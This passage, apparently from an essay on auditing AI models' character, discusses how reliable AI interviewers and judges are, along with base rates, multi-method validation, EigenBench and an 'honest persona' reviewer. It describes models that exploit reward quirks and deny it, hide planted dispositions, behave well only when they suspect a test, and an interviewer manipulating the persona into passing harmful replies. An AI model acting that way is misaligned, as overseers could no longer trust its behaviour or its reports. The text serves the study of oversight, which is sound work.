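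The first figure is low mostly because the answers differed little from one another, so it doesn't show that Haiku was a poor judge. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, the same measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. An interviewer that reliably separates a sycophantic model from a blunt one may therefore look unreliable when a developer uses it to compare three versions of the same model.

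Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. Haiku got 4.7% of verdicts wrong, nearly always by being too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so rewriting those five would be a good first step. Where correct verdicts aren't available, Zhu recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions, which at least shows whether its decisions depend on the wording.

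A developer can do the same for character by running the interviewer on targets with and without planted dispositions. The targets should be about as capable as the model the developer wants to assess, because an error rate measured on weak targets may be wrong for a strong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underestimated the accuracy of better models. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers.

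Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that limits how many of those known answers a weak judge can replace. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number needed by more than half. A developer that would need people to label 1,000 transcripts to get a precise enough estimate would still need at least 500 labeled, even with a weak judge's verdicts on a million more.

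### What a positive verdict means

Suppose 2% of targets have some disposition, and an assessment catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity). Of 1,000 targets, 20 have the disposition, and the assessment flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 that don't. So only 16 of the 65 positive verdicts, about a quarter, are right.

A second assessment of the 65 flagged targets could help a great deal, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. The table is based on a second assessment that also catches 80% of the targets with the disposition.

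| Assessments that flag the target | Correct flags | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Both, with independent errors | 13 | 2 | 84% |
| Both, where the second repeats 60% of the false alarms | 13 | 29 | 30% |

A second interview by a copy of the same model will probably give results like those in the last row. Requiring two flags makes the assessment miss 7 of the 20 targets with the disposition instead of 4.

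A developer who knows the error rates can still estimate how common the disposition is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%, which is the correct rate. But a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were really 4%, the true rate would be 3.3%, and if it were 6%, the true rate would be 0.7%. The same calculation can estimate the share of a single model's replies that are sycophantic, which is more useful to a developer with only one model to assess.

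### Agreement between different methods

A disposition that shows up only in interviews may be a product of the interviews. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a test for this. They described reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. To apply their test, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations:

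1. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree clearly better than chance.
2. They should agree more than measurements of different traits by different methods.
3. They should also agree more than measurements of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Measurements often fail the third requirement. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a study that used interviews and a checklist of descriptive traits to measure 57 people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers. The interview scores for the three attitudes correlated with one another between 0.64 and 0.76, but the correlations between interview and checklist scores for the same attitude were 0.40 for fathers, −0.10 for bosses and 0.23 for peers. The interview scores seem to have depended more on something about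 being interviewed than on whom the person was talking about. Without the checklist, the correlation of 0.64 between attitudes to fathers and bosses might have looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority.

A developer could apply the test to sycophancy and deceit in, say, 30 models, using interviews, situational tests and deployment logs. A situational test gives every model the same tasks and records what each model does, and the logs record how each model treats real users. The table shows two sets of invented correlations between the models' scores.

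| Comparison | Scores mostly reflect the traits | Scores mostly reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in interviews and sycophancy in logs | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Sycophancy in interviews and deceit in interviews | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy in interviews and deceit in logs | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the last column, the judge may simply like some models' manner and give them good scores for everything. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

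The methods need to be as independent as possible. If one judge model scores both the interviews and the logs, its bias could make the two sets of scores agree. Evaluation awareness can also affect both interviews and situational tests. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would score well on both, and only the logs would show it behaving worse.

Logs are the closest equivalent to the records that forensic assessors compare with a prisoner's account, but they have gaps. Before release, a developer has only logs from its own staff's use, and employees may treat a model differently than the public would. Logs also cover only the situations that arose, and a model that would deceive an auditor may never have met one. Other collateral information, such as the training data, records of earlier versions and other organisations' test results, can fill some of the gaps. Earlier versions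 are a weak guide to a disposition that only the latest round of training introduced.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how badly methods of assessing a model's character can disagree. Contreras asked 25 models to rate themselves on 300 statements about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers, and repeated every question 30 times. The models' scores were almost identical from one run to the next, with correlations of at least 0.965. But their self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of samples of their replies to ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The questionnaire also used direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios to measure the same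 tendencies, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (a correlation of −0.07).

Contreras also had three strong models judge the replies. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model engages with and adapts to the user, self-ratings correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the self-ratings only against model judges would have thought them fairly valid. With only 25 models, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for other comparisons), but it is a good reason to collect human ratings too.

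### Models judging one another

Human ratings are expensive, and *EigenBench* tries to avoid them by giving more weight to judges whose own behaviour the other models rate highly. This could suit a developer with several weak judges, who wouldn't have to decide in advance which to trust. Each judge reads two models' replies to the same question, comments on each in turn, and then picks the one that better follows the constitution. The judge isn't told which models wrote the replies, and those models aren't shown the criteria. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.

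To check the method, the researchers applied it to 448 graduate-level science questions that do have right answers, and hid the answers from the judges. The resulting ranking of 15 models put 93 of the 105 pairs in the right order. When people compared replies for kindness, their scores differed from the models' scores about as much as they differed from each other's.

The science result may not apply to character. Models that know more science tend to agree on the right answers and make more scattered mistakes, so their agreement is evidence that an answer is right. When models agree about character, it may be only because they all prefer gushing replies. The paper also acknowledges that plain-speaking models may not be better judges of plain speaking, even though kind models are probably better judges of kindness.

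*EigenBench* measures average behaviour, mostly on questions from a Reddit forum, so a model that flatters only Anthropic's researchers, like one in *AuditBench*, would probably look normal. No interviewer follows up on odd replies, so a disposition that appears only under sustained pressure would go unnoticed. The scores are also relative, so the ranking could stay the same if every model became more deceitful by the same amount.

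### A second persona inside the target

Another approach is to get evidence from the target's own internal activity. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a second, "honest" persona into a model as a small set of additional weights that developers can switch on and off. The model first replies to the user with these weights off. The developer then switches them on and adds a line, such as an instruction to review the reply for misconduct. The persona writes a review that ends with a verdict of pass or fail. The user never sees the review, and it can't affect the original reply.

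A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the training examples. It wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that invited misbehaviour, for example by telling the model not to upset the author of an essay it was reviewing. Sonnet then compared the replies to both and wrote the reviews that an honest persona should give. Seeing both replies gave it better evidence of what had influenced the model than someone who saw only one would have.

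Dietz and colleagues tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit imaginary quirks in how its training rewarded it, and to deny doing so. One such quirk was a supposed preference for replies that mention countries' populations in brackets. Dietz writes in *Split Personality Training*, a separate account of the project, that outsiders can see that such a reply is odd but can only guess why.

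| Reviewer | Bad replies flagged | Clean replies cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The persona was 96.0% accurate overall. It did equally well when its training left out every topic related to exploiting rewards, so it hadn't simply memorised that kind of misconduct. In many reviews, it named the quirk the model was exploiting.

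Even at these error rates, if just 2% of replies were bad, only about 30% of the persona's flags would be right, because it would still flag 4.7% of the clean replies. The reported accuracy is for the best of several review instructions, and most of the evidence comes from this one altered model. In a separate test on a smaller model, Dietz and colleagues estimated that about half of the measured effect came from clues in the text rather than knowledge of what the model had been doing. A determined interviewer can also manipulate the persona. Petri got one model's persona to pass harmful replies after about four attempts on average, though adding one sentence to the review instruction protected another model's persona for at least 50 attempts.

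The method avoids part of the problem of a weak judge, since the persona has the target's own knowledge and reasoning. But it requires access to the target's weights, which outside testers rarely have for the strongest models. It also needs a good teacher model to write the training reviews. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than the models it wrote reviews for, but a developer has no stronger model to write reviews for its best one. If a weaker model wrote them, the persona might learn to repeat that model's guesses instead of drawing on the target's own knowledge.

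### An experiment to settle the question

None of this measures how much a gap in ability harms the assessment. Gautam and colleagues varied the interviewer but left out every combination in which it was smaller than the target. A better experiment would include those combinations and vary four things independently.

To measure the effect of interviewer strength, five models of increasing capability would each interview every target. The interviewers should come from at least two model families, so that familiarity with the target isn't mistaken for skill.

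The targets would be five models spanning the same range of strength as the interviewers, so some interviewers would be much weaker than their target, some equally strong and some much stronger.

Each target would have a scripted interview, a semi-structured interview with set topics, and a free interview. The same people would write the script and choose the topics for everyone, without knowing the planted dispositions. Every interviewer would send identical messages in the scripted interviews, so any difference between interviewers there must come from chance or from how they judge the answers.

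A test of concealment would use three versions of each target for each of ten dispositions: one that shows the disposition openly, one trained to hide it, and a clean one without it. The clean versions are needed to measure the false-alarm rate, because without them an interviewer that reported the disposition in every target would look perfect.

With five runs of each combination, this comes to 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 10 × 5, or 11,250 interviews. Before starting, the researchers should use prompts known to trigger the dispositions to check that they are equally strong in the small and large targets. Otherwise, if training had failed to instil a disposition properly in the large models, they would appear to be hiding it well.

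To separate drawing out evidence from judging it, someone who knows the planted disposition would mark whether it appears in each transcript. A weak judge and a strong one, neither of which knows what was planted, would then assess the same transcripts. The main analysis could fit

hit rate − false-alarm rate = a + b × I − c × T − d × max(0, T − I)

where I is the interviewer's strength and T is the target's, measured on the same scale. The last term is zero until the target becomes stronger than the interviewer, so d measures the extra harm done by being the weaker of the two.

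| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| d is close to zero | Strong targets are harder for everyone, and being weaker than the target does no special harm |
| d is large only for targets that conceal | Weak interviewers fail because targets outwit them, and may be adequate when targets have nothing to hide |
| d is large in free interviews and small in scripted ones | A good script can replace much of the interviewer's skill |
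| Scripts miss dispositions that free interviews by strong models find | Skilled follow-up questions are worth paying for |
| The disposition appears in weak interviewers' transcripts, but only the strong judge notices it | Weak models can interview if a better judge reads the results |

Planted dispositions may make all the interviewers look better than they are. Researchers plant tendencies that they can name, and an interviewer trained on similar research may think of the same ones. As with *AuditBench*'s targets, narrow training may also leave clearer traces. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three of Campbell and Fiske's requirements to models playing assigned personas, and 68% of the tests met all three. Different methods of measuring the same trait had an average correlation of 0.73. In Contreras's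 study of models without assigned personas, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09. The two studies used different methods, but a clear role seems easier to measure than whatever character a model has by default.

On the other hand, some natural dispositions may be easier to find than the concealed planted ones, because the model does not hide them. The researchers could include some older models whose unwanted tendencies were discovered only after release. They would need interviewers trained before those tendencies became public, since later training data might describe them.
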